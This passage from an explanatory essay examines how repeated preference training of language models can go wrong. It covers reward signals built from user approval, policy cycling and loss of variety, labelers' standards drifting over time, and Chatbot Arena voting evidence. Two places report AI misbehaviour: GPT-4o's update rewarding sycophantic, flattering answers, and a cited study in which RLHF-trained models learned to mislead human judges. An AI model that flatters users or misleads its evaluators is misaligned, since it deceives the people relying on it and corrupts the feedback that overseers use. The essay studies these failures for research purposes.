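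The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI defending the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but also concluding that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Users presumably approved of both agreeable and helpful answers because they liked reading them, and a thumbs-up does not distinguish between the two.

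*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Testers were told to look at tone and style, but not explicitly at sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, came out in its favour, and OpenAI released it.

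Those A/B tests collected fresh human feedback on the latest policy, which is what the argument for self-correction relies on. They did not expose the error because they measured much the same immediate approval that the new signal had rewarded. Another round of such feedback would more likely have strengthened the behaviour than removed it. The reward model may have predicted users' reactions quite accurately, but those reactions did not reflect the standard the developers wanted the model to meet. OpenAI's first explanation, also quoted by Futurism, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

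The evidence from this episode is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and it covers a single update, so it cannot show an error growing over several rounds. The correction came after users complained in words about the model's behaviour, and OpenAI learned from those complaints what thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and A/B tests had not shown. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI then promised changes to training techniques and system prompts to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

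## Why repeated training can cycle or lose variety even if labelers never change

Repeated training can go wrong even without the errors in the reward model or feedback described so far. Chen, He, Jordan and Yao show this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, which assumes that labelers' preferences are known exactly and never change. The policy can still cycle endlessly among responses or settle almost entirely on one, depending on those preferences and a few settings that developers choose.

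### The update rule

Take one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. A table gives, for each pair, the probability $P(i \succ j)$ that labelers prefer response $i$ to response $j$. In every round the policy moves straight to the optimum of IPO, the direct method that works with win probabilities. Developers choose three numbers:

- $\lambda$ is the on-policy share of the data. The responses that labelers compare come from the current policy with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise from a fixed older distribution $\pi_0$.
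- $\rho$ is the degree to which developers refresh the reference policy. At $\rho = 0$ the reference never changes, and at $\rho = 1$ it is always the latest policy.
- $b$ is the update strength, which equals $1/\kappa$ in the IPO formula given earlier.

Write $\mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$ for the mixture that supplies the comparisons in round $t$, and $w_t(i) = \sum_j P(i \succ j)\,\mu_t(j)$ for the average win rate of response $i$ against that mixture. The next policy is

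$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\rho}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\rho}\;e^{\,b\,w_t(i)}.$$

The first factor carries the current policy forward, the second pulls it back towards the original reference, and the third favours responses that win often. The rule is easier to follow for the odds between two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(i)}{\pi_{t+1}(j)} = \rho\,\log\frac{\pi_t(i)}{\pi_t(j)} + (1-\rho)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)} + b\,\big[w_t(i)-w_t(j)\big].$$

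The feedback loop runs through $w_t$, because a response's win rate depends on which rivals the policy currently produces.

### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose labelers as a group prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. With $a = 0.3$, each response beats the next 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reference policy and the older data are both even mixtures of the three. Training then doesn't change a policy that gives each response a third of the time, because each response wins half its comparisons.

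If A becomes slightly too common, C starts to win more often, because C beats A. Training makes C more common, which favours B, which in turn favours A. Near the even mixture, each round keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the existing deviation and adds a new part at right angles to it, $ab\lambda/\sqrt{3}$ times as large as the old deviation. By Pythagoras, the deviation grows if

$$\rho^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

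For $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the condition for cycling becomes $b\lambda > 5$. Cycling starts above $b = 5$ when all the data are on-policy ($\lambda = 1$), and above $b = 10$ when half come from the older distribution.

At $b = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a policy that starts with 90% of its probability on A has 83% on C after two rounds, 86% on B after three, and 91% on A after five. In each of the five rounds, labelers would prefer the new policy's responses to the previous policy's about 58% to 70% of the time. A developer who compared each version with the previous one would therefore see five improvements in a row, even though the final policy favors A about as strongly as the first did.

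Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point if

$$\rho + \frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\| < 1,$$

where the norm measures how strongly the table's margins can amplify a change in the policy. Here it is $\sqrt{3}\,a$, or about 0.52, so the guarantee covers only $b$ below about 1.9 at $\lambda = 1$. Between 1.9 and 5, small deviations from the even mixture die out, but neither result settles what happens to a policy that starts far away.

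The gap probably arises mostly because the proof adds the two effects as if they pointed in the same direction and assumes that the policy always reacts to a change in win rates as strongly as any policy could. At $b = 4$, the policy that starts with 90% on A spirals inwards, and after 20 rounds all three shares are within two percentage points of one third, though this doesn't prove that the same happens from every starting point.

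DPO behaves similarly, but its instability condition has $16a^2b^2\lambda^2/3$ in place of $a^2b^2\lambda^2/3$, which lowers the threshold in this example from 5 to 1.25. The threshold is lower because DPO converts win rates into Bradley-Terry scores, and near an even split a small gap in win rates becomes a score gap four times as large.

### What older data can cost

Training on older comparisons makes the policy more stable because the set of rival responses changes more slowly, but it can also keep the policy on an inferior response. Suppose response A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. Against an even mixture of all three, B wins 66% of the time and A wins 51%, so training favours B even though labelers slightly prefer A to B.

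With purely on-policy data and a fully refreshed reference policy, this corrects itself. C disappears from the comparisons, and B loses the easy wins that had raised its average. Once the policy produces almost only B, A wins 51% of comparisons against it and starts to gain. If half the comparisons still come from the old even mixture, B's average win rate stays at 58%, compared with 51% for A, and the policy keeps producing B.

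This is an instance of a general result. Chen and colleagues show that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO does not make it the most probable.

### When preferences form a consistent ranking

Preferences can also be *strongly transitive*, meaning that labelers' choices follow a ranking and are at least as clear when two responses are further apart in it. Every Bradley-Terry table has this property. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every rival, so its average win rate is at least as high whatever the policy currently produces. Unless the two do equally well against every rival, the higher one gains on the lower one in every round.

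Two responses are enough to show where this leads. If labelers choose A over B 60% of the time, A's average win rate exceeds B's by exactly 0.1, because A leads by 50% to 40% when the rival is A and by 60% to 50% when it is B. With an even reference policy, the logarithm of the odds therefore follows

$$r_{t+1} = \rho\, r_t + 0.1\,b.$$

When developers fully refresh the reference policy ($\rho = 1$), the odds compound without limit, as in the earlier bouncing-ball example. At $b = 5$, they reach 148 to 1 after ten rounds. As rounds continue, the policy's entropy, a measure of variety, approaches zero and the policy almost always gives the same response, even though labelers would still choose B 40% of the time.

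Anchoring to the original reference policy limits this growth. For $\rho$ below 1, the log odds level off at $0.1\,b/(1-\rho)$, so B never disappears, but this limit can be very high.

| Refresh of the reference, $\rho$ | Cycling starts above ($a = 0.3$, $\lambda = 1$) | Final odds of A over B ($b = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $b = 5.8$ | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | $b = 5.0$ | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | $b = 2.5$ | 148 to 1 |
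| 1 | any positive $b$ | no limit |

A more varied reference policy would shift the final odds by a fixed factor without changing how much training adds to them.

Chen and colleagues list a larger share of on-policy data among the factors that strengthen concentration. In the two-response case, the share has no effect, since A leads by 0.1 against either rival. With more responses, a larger share can strengthen or weaken concentration. On-policy data replace weak rivals with strong ones, which often separates good responses more sharply. They also remove middling rivals, against which the gap between the best and worst responses is widest. The case for using older data to stabilise training is therefore stronger for cycles than for concentration.

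### When concentration is a fault

If one response is better for nearly everyone, a policy that always gives it achieves the goal of preference training. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defends a version of this view, that a language model should return the response that beats every alternative in a majority vote, if one exists. No such response exists when preferences form a cycle.

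The 60% in the example could come from two different groups of labelers. Perhaps everyone would prefer A on reflection and 40% of the choices are mistakes, in which case always giving A is right. Or perhaps 40% of people reliably want B, and a policy that always gives A never gives them what they want. Both groups produce the same table of preferences, so a method that uses only the table cannot distinguish them.

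Munos and colleagues give an example where choosing a single "best" response looks arbitrary. Three types of people are about equally common, and each type has one firm preference among three responses and is otherwise indifferent. Together, these preferences form a cycle. Maximising a Bradley-Terry score selects one response exclusively if a given type is slightly rarer than the others, and a different one if that type is slightly more common. Munos and colleagues instead propose using the *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, it gives all three responses about equally often and changes only slightly when the mix of people changes slightly.

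In the rock-paper-scissors case, that equilibrium is the even mixture around which repeated IPO circles. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD, an algorithm that reaches a regularised version of the equilibrium. It compares the policy's responses with those from a blend of the current and initial policies, rather than with each other. The blend steadies training in much the same way as older data does.

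Concentration that is harmless on one prompt can also spread to others, because a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. The model of Chen and colleagues leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the effect in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. As the policy settled on its answers to questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions, where variety was still useful.

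As the compliments example showed, lost variety also makes a reward model's errors harder to correct.

### Simulations built from human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on tables built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five criteria at random and turned the difference between the two ratings into a win probability with the logistic function. This gave 118 tables with a cycle and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They left out the remaining 2,455, which were neither.

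They then applied the update rule to each table for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. On the cyclic tables, the policy's average swings grew with both $\rho$ and the product $b\lambda$, though they varied widely between tables. On the consistent tables, a larger $\rho$ or $b$ drove entropy towards zero. A larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to the simple reading of the theory. The main patterns held on the example tables when the researchers replaced each exact probability with the result of five simulated comparisons.

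In the simulations, the predicted behaviour occurred even without a perfectly symmetrical cycle. They provide little evidence about how often people's preferences cycle, because choosing a criterion at random for each pair can create a cycle by itself. A might beat B on correctness, B beat C on brevity and C beat A on coherence, even if every rater who weighed all the criteria together would rank the three consistently. Averaging over the criteria for every pair would probably have produced fewer cycles than the 118 in the experiment.

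### How often people's preferences cycle

There is little direct evidence on whether human preferences form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The closest thing to a direct test is a study of images, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026). Professional designers compared every pair of four AI-generated designs for each prompt, with five designers judging each of nine criteria. No designer's choices contained a cycle, but the designers kept comparing until their ranking settled, which could have removed some. Majority preferences within the groups of five cycled no more often than the 21% expected from random rankings, which still allows for a fair number of cycles.

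The largest body of human comparisons of text comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted held-out votes at most about 0.02% better than a single score per language model, and did worse on pairs of language models that were not in their training data. However, votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as single Bradley-Terry scores implied, perhaps because people judge near-copies on the few details that differ.

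*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a less orderly pattern in a selection of Arena models. GPT-4 beat all the others, but the win rates as a whole did not fit a single ordering. These are raw frequencies, so some of the disorder may be due to chance. Both analyses also average over thousands of prompts, so cycles among the answers to a single prompt could cancel out.

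Theoretical estimates of how often majority cycles occur vary widely. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings over three responses produced a majority cycle. If labelers rank responses at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real labelers agree with each other much more than random rankings would, and a cycle among poor responses has little effect on a policy that rarely produces them.

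Failing to find cycles is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because a small dataset would miss most of them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test, so that consistent preferences must be shown from the data rather than assumed. For three responses with observed preferences of exactly 60–40 in each pair, the result passes the test's 5% threshold only after about 105 comparisons per pair, or over 300 judgements for a single prompt. Cycling in real preference training therefore remains possible but undemonstrated, whereas the concentration result requires only a consistent ranking.

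### Loss of variety in trained models

Researchers have measured falling variety in language models, though mostly within a single training run. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy declined continuously during RLHF. Entropy stayed higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, coding and logic, where users often want a narrow set of answers.

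Fine-tuning on example answers can also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through successive stages of training. This fine-tuning removed 62% of the original variety in one line and 38% in the other, averaged over 15 tasks. Preference training with DPO then removed more from the second line than from the first, which had less variety left, but it slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

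The result also depends on how researchers define variety. On creative-writing prompts in the same study, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the first line of models, while the measure for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *REI* (2026) describes a similar split in models trained by reinforcement learning to propose research ideas. Their wording stayed varied while their ideas narrowed towards one of five categories, so measuring wording alone would have missed the loss.

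None of these studies tracked variety over successive rounds of human comparisons. The closest is the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which the policy carried over from one round to the next lost variety, but a simulated labeler made the comparisons.

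## What it means for a labeler's standard to drift

The loops described so far can run even if labelers never change how they judge. If reading a model's answers also changes the labelers' standard, they judge the same answers differently, and the next round of training uses those changed judgements. It is hard to show that this has happened, because many other changes also alter the labels people give.

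Suppose a labeler scores a response $y$ by rating each of its features and adding the ratings up with weights:

$$u_t(y) = \sum_j w_{j,t}\, f_j(y).$$

The features $f_j$ might be accuracy and polish, and the weights $w_{j,t}$ are the labeler's standard at time $t$. *Standard drift* is a change in the relative sizes of these weights that would not have happened if the labeler had not seen the model's outputs. If a labeler starts to care more about accuracy because she took a statistics course, her standard has changed but has not drifted in this sense.

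Health researchers have a similar problem when patients rate their condition before and after an illness. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) reviews three ways in which the meaning of such a rating can change. Someone who rates their back pain 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain 3 after experiencing renal colic, because the top of the scale now stands for worse pain (recalibration). After a car crash that limits movement, relationships may come to matter more for quality of life than physical functioning does (reprioritisation). After depression, someone who used to think of exhaustion as physical may count it as part of mental health (reconceptualisation). Standard drift corresponds to reprioritisation, and also to reconceptualisation if we treat a newly relevant feature as one whose weight rises from zero. Recalibration needs separate treatment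 because comparisons may not reveal it.

### What comparisons can reveal

A labeler rates two answers to the same prompt. Answer A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for polish, and answer B scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for polish. She gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and polish a weight of 0.3, so A's total is $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.4$ and B's is 2.3. She approves any answer with a total of at least 2. Her standard could then change in two ways. She could mark every answer down by one point, or she could give accuracy and polish equal weight.

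| | A | B | Preferred | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | A | both |
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3, markdown of 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | A | neither |
| Equal weights | 2.0 | 2.5 | B | both |
| Equal weights, markdown of 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | B | neither |

The markdown changes both approvals but not the preference, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks A about 52% of the time with or without it. With equal weights, she picks A about 38% of the time. Because only score differences matter, a reward model fitted to comparisons cannot learn that labelers have become stricter with all responses. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn this, but it may treat the added strictness as a decline in the responses.

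Exam boards call a uniform change in strictness *rater severity drift*. The model in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives each examiner a separate severity for each period and subtracts it from the candidate's ability. If the same examiner had to choose between two candidates, the severity would cancel, just as a labeler's uniform markdown does when comparing two responses. Exam-marking methods that measure only severity would therefore miss the kind of change that matters most for comparisons.

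A labeler who becomes stricter can change her preference if she marks one response down more than the other. Suppose she becomes stricter only about rough writing, so she now gives A's polish 0 instead of 1, while B keeps its 3. With her original weights, A falls to 2.1 and B wins. This can look like a change in her weights, a difficulty that response shift researchers also face. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that uneven recalibration can be mistaken for reprioritisation, and vice versa. The distinction matters less for preference training, since the label changes either way.

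Some comparison tasks also contain an absolute judgement. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) include the option "Neither response is valid", and voters on Chatbot Arena can answer that both responses are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the Chatbot Arena option as a threshold, where a voter rejects both responses if even the better one falls below it. If the threshold rises, more pairs drop out of the decisive votes. Win rates can then change because they are calculated from a different set of pairs, even if nobody has changed their weights.

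How much a comparison reveals about drift also depends on the pair of answers. Suppose A is one point better than B on accuracy and two points worse on polish. If the labeler puts weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on polish, A leads B by $3w-2$, so the preference flips when $w$ falls below two thirds. A labeler who started at 0.7 would need only a small change to prefer B. If A were better on both features, the labeler would prefer A under any positive weights, so even thousands of such comparisons would show nothing about drift. Doubling both weights makes the labeler's choices more decisive without changing which answer the labeler prefers.

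With enough varied pairs, researchers can estimate the features' relative weights by using logistic regression to predict labelers' choices from the differences in features. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for 12 features of chatbot answers, including the number of headings and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. Estimating the weights at two dates would show whether they had changed, provided labelers still saw the same features in the same responses, which they often don't.

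### Changes that can pass for drift

**The pairs become harder.** In the data for *Llama 2*, the share of near-ties rose sharply over 14 weekly batches, while clear preferences became rarer. Meta attributed this to better models producing pairs that are harder to separate. But during those weeks Meta also added labelers, existing labelers became more familiar with the work, and the developers deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations. For the next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers made prompts more complex as the model improved. Developers can test whether the pairs became harder by having labelers compare pairs from the first batch again. If labelers separate the old pairs as clearly as before, the new ones are harder.

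**The labelers are different people.** Suppose 80% of labelers use the weights 0.7 and 0.3 and the rest use equal weights. As a group, they pick A about 50% of the time. If turnover reverses those proportions, A's share falls to 41%, although no labeler's weights have changed. Restricting the analysis to people who labeled at both dates removes this effect, but only if the records identify individuals. Chatbot Arena, for example, derives its voter identifiers from network addresses, which several people may share.

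**The guidelines change.** *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tells labelers to call one response "much better" if there are major differences in readability and formatting. A revision that told them to ignore formatting would immediately change how much it counts in their judgments. Such revisions are probably most common in the calibration weeks at the start of a data contract, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that the buyer throws away much of the first batches. One test for this kind of drift is to have the same labelers judge the same pairs under the old guidelines. If they return to their old choices, their judgments had shifted because they were following the new instructions.

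A plain answer may look worse beside a polished one than it does alone. If B's polish makes the gap between A and B feel like 3 points instead of 2, B wins even though the labeler's weights have not changed. To test for this, researchers can have labelers rate A's polish beside a plain answer, then beside B, then beside the plain answer again. If the rating drops and recovers, the cause is the answer shown beside A. Asking for a separate rating of each answer also helps, but the ratings will not always agree with the choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a long line of experiments in which people choose one option and give the other a higher score.

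**Labelers use the scale more strictly.** The table above suggests a way to test for this, which is to collect both approvals and preferences on the same pairs. If approvals fall while preferences stay the same, labelers may have raised their threshold, or they may be noticing more faults. Chen, Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these two explanations with their voting data.

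**Labelers get tired.** *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives the simplest model of carelessness, in which a labeler judges a pair properly with some probability and otherwise tosses a coin. If a careful labeler would pick A 80% of the time and is careful in 60% of cases, A's share falls to 68%. Coin tosses can move A's share towards 50% but not past it, so they can't explain a reversed majority. But tired labelers may also skim, and polish is easier to notice than a factual error. If a labeler registers only half of A's advantage in accuracy, that advantage contributes 0.35 points instead of 0.7, and B wins because its polish contributes 0.6. The labels are then the same as if she had begun to care less about accuracy.

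Retesting labelers after a rest distinguishes ordinary tiredness from drift. Timestamps can also help. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) treats lengthening runs of identical labels as a sign that people have stopped deliberating. Lasting strain is harder to rule out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions could push many labelers' choices in the same direction for long periods, so that collecting more labels would not average out the effect. They also note that preference datasets usually omit what a labeler had seen before and how long she had been working.

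**Labelers become more skilled, or a persuasive answer misleads them.** Suppose a new labeler overlooks a mistake in B and gives it 3 for accuracy, so B scores 3.0 overall and beats A. With practice she notices the mistake, B drops to 2.3, and she picks A. A more persuasive version of B could mislead her into picking B again. Her weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. Exam boards check scorers' skill by mixing in responses that experts have already scored, which the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes as common practice.

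Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used questions with known answers to measure the opposite problem. They gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, showed them a model's argument, and paid them twice as much for a right decision. People made more errors after the model had been trained with RLHF. Because they were paid for accuracy, the result reflects how well they could judge correctness rather than how much they valued it.

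Pointing out the mistake in B directly tests whether the labeler missed it or now cares less about accuracy. A labeler who then returns to A still values accuracy as before, while one who understands the mistake and still prefers B is giving accuracy less weight.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log odds of a labeler's choice as a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in value and the labeler's attention. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good or that an important difference is hard to see. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate value, attention and default tendency. If attention is equally low for every pair, it only shrinks the fitted scores. If attention varies between pairs, the scores can rank the answers in the wrong order, even when most labelers choose correctly in every pair.

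### A study that could detect drift

Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose the core of a suitable experiment, which is to expose people to stronger or weaker AI and then have everyone judge the same saved pairs of answers.

1. Researchers assemble a *frozen set* of pairs, whose prompts and responses never change. All the labelers judge it.
2. The researchers randomly assign half of the labelers to several weeks of comparing a new model's outputs. The other half spend the same hours comparing older responses, under the same guidelines.
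3. After a few days' rest, both groups judge the frozen set again, with the order of the responses reversed. They choose between the responses and also approve or reject each one.
4. At both dates, fresh labelers recruited in the same way judge the set once.

The frozen set needs pairs for which the preference flips at different accuracy weights. If one response leads by 1 point in accuracy and the other by $g$ points in polish, the preference flips at an accuracy weight of $g/(1+g)$. For $g$ = 1, 2 and 3, that weight is 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75. A drift from 0.7 to 0.6 would reverse only the middle pair, which helps to locate the change. Some other pairs should contain known mistakes, marked for the labelers on both occasions.

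Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the exposed group's share of choices for the more accurate response before and after, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the other group's. The estimated effect of exposure is

$$(E_2 - E_1) - (C_2 - C_1).$$

If the exposed group goes from 52% to 38% and the other from 52% to 50%, the estimate is a fall of 12 percentage points. The parts of the design exclude different explanations for it:

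| Part of the design | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Identical saved pairs | Harder comparisons, and a changed contrast within the pair |
| The same people at both dates | Turnover |
| Random assignment, equal hours, shared guidelines | General practice, revised guidelines, outside events |
| Rest before the second judging | Fatigue, and contrast with outputs just read |
| Approval of each response as well as a choice | Stricter use of the scale |
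| Marked mistakes | Greater skill, and being misled |
| Fresh labelers | Having judged the same pairs before |

Random assignment alone is not enough. Reading a new model's outputs might make people better at finding errors, or more tired, than reading older ones. Both would be real effects of exposure, but the study would still have to distinguish them from a change in the weights people apply when judging outputs. People may also drop out of one group more often than the other, so researchers would need to report who left and test how much that could alter the result.

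National school assessments already use frozen sets. NAEP, the main US programme, gives current scorers a pool of responses that others scored in an earlier assessment. In 2020, for example, scorers re-marked reading answers from nine-year-olds tested in 2012, as documented in NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. But *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the usual measures of agreement and change can mislead when researchers select responses by their old scores. A preference study would run a similar risk if it kept only the pairs on which labelers had first been decisive.

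People also contradict themselves without any drift. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same saved pairs again after three days, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. An imbalance would indicate drift, with more choices moving towards polish than towards accuracy. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) checked for such an imbalance using hidden repeats in a labelling task. One labeler changed 19 of 80 labels, but moved items into the category of interest three times and out of it four times, which gives no sign of drift.

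With so much noise, the study would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52% and 38% at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 195 independent judgements per group in a single comparison of the two groups. Repeated judgements by one person are not independent, so the researchers would need many labelers as well as many pairs.

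The hardest part of the experiment to arrange is a group that has not seen model outputs. Labelers in both groups may use chatbots at home, so the experiment measures the effect of additional exposure. If everyday use has already changed how all the labelers weigh the qualities of a response, the two groups may hardly differ. A difference between the fresh labelers of the first date and those of the second would then be weak evidence of such a change, since people who sign up later may differ in other ways.

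## Evidence that model outputs change how people judge

No published study appears to isolate standard drift in preference training. Companies that train in rounds could easily collect some of the data such a study would need by repeating a few pairs in each weekly batch, but none seems to have published its labelers' agreement on fixed pairs from one round to the next. The nearest evidence comes from public votes on chatbots, from people who judged the same thing twice for other reasons, and from experiments on how AI systems affect users' judgement.

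### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models until a visitor has voted, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen and colleagues selected the votes on pairs in which neither model should have changed. They kept models with published weights and dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613. They dropped names such as "gemini-pro", which can point to a new model without notice. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

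For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters judged most pairs for only a few months, so this trend combines many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs collected at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The average early vote and the average late vote were about five months apart.

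By the site's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

Although the models were fixed, the prompts varied, and people may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. The voting log contains no prompt text, so the researchers controlled for its tags for language, difficulty and type of task instead. This only reduced the rise to 1.63 points a month. For easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points. For the prompts that recur most often, which come closest to a repeated question, it was 1.61 points, but the standard error of 0.96 makes this weak evidence.

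A company could also have changed how it ran a fixed model, such as by giving it new hidden instructions. Such changes often alter the length of a model's answers. The rise was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month, for pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length. It also continued between edits to the voting page.

Voter turnover does not explain all of the rise in rejections. Among the 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. When the same identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later, the estimate was 2.30 points, from 11,642 votes. Shared network addresses could still hide some turnover, but to explain these increases, it would have to run in the same direction nearly everywhere.

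Newcomers were also harsher. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers. Voting on Arena can't have made them stricter, unless they had voted before under another address. They may have already used good chatbots elsewhere, or the site may have begun to attract more demanding users.

Arena also provides something close to an experiment on exposure, because the site chooses which models a voter sees. People who had just drawn a strong model were not harsher in their next vote, as they would be if a strong answer made the next ones look worse. When the better model in the previous vote was 100 rating points stronger, the chance of a rejection changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.07. A large short-term contrast effect is therefore unlikely, at least among voters who stayed for another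 vote. Slow adaptation remains possible, especially if people see most good answers outside Arena.

Another result suggests that the voters changed rather than the models. Of 18 models with enough data, 17 had a significant rise in rejections on pairs that included them, averaging 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly trend from pairs without that model and subtracted it from the model's results, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. A single shift among voters would produce this pattern, and it is a much likelier explanation than 17 supposedly fixed models each getting worse separately.

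Whether better AI caused the shift is much less certain. Nobody recorded which other systems the voters used. The average strength of Arena's models also rose almost linearly with calendar time (correlation 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of exposure to better models from the effect of other steady changes over those months, such as a possible decline in novelty.

### Whether the voters' weights changed

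Voters can reject more answers without changing how they weigh an answer's qualities, and those weights matter most for training on comparisons. How often the stronger model won decisive votes, those in which voters chose one answer, is therefore more relevant than the rejection rate. In 2024 it won 66.5% of them, with no trend. The 95% interval for the total change over more than seven months ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points, while rejections on unchanged pairs rose by about 14 points.

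This result is weak evidence of a stable standard, because "stronger" means only that a model had the higher overall rating. Suppose the stronger model writes the more polished answer in half of the pairs and the plainer one in the other half. If voters come to care more about polish, the stronger model's share of votes might rise from 66% to 72% in the first half and fall from 66% to 60% in the second. The average would stay at 66% even though preferences had shifted in every pair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled share could hide such changes.

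The share was also less stable in 2023. In the first months it fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, then partly recovered, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Few people voted in the first months, and on a small set of models, so the early fall could reflect careless voting as easily as a change in taste.

Estimating the weights themselves at several dates would be more informative. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, has suitable data. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used 127,092 of its decisive votes to estimate which features of an answer are associated with winning, after adjusting for which model wrote it. An answer had 11.0% higher odds of winning if it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 16.8% higher odds if its vocabulary was more varied by the same amount.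 These estimates pool votes from different dates. The researchers resampled their data by calendar week, but this only measures how much the results depend on particular weeks and could miss a steady rise or fall in a weight.

Splitting the votes by date would be easy. Interpreting the result would be harder, because the apparent weight on bold text varies with circumstances that can change over time:

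- In conversations with a single question, bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning. In longer conversations the figure was 3.1%. Longer conversations supplied about 11% of the votes, and if that share grew to half, the average would fall from roughly 14% to 9% without any change in how people judge.
- Without length and vocabulary in the analysis, the figure for bold text was 20.4% instead of 11.0%, because longer answers tend to contain more of it. If new models combined the two differently, their habits could pass for a change in voters' taste.

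The dataset also has no voter identifiers, so it could not reveal whether the same people had changed.

### How much judgements move on their own

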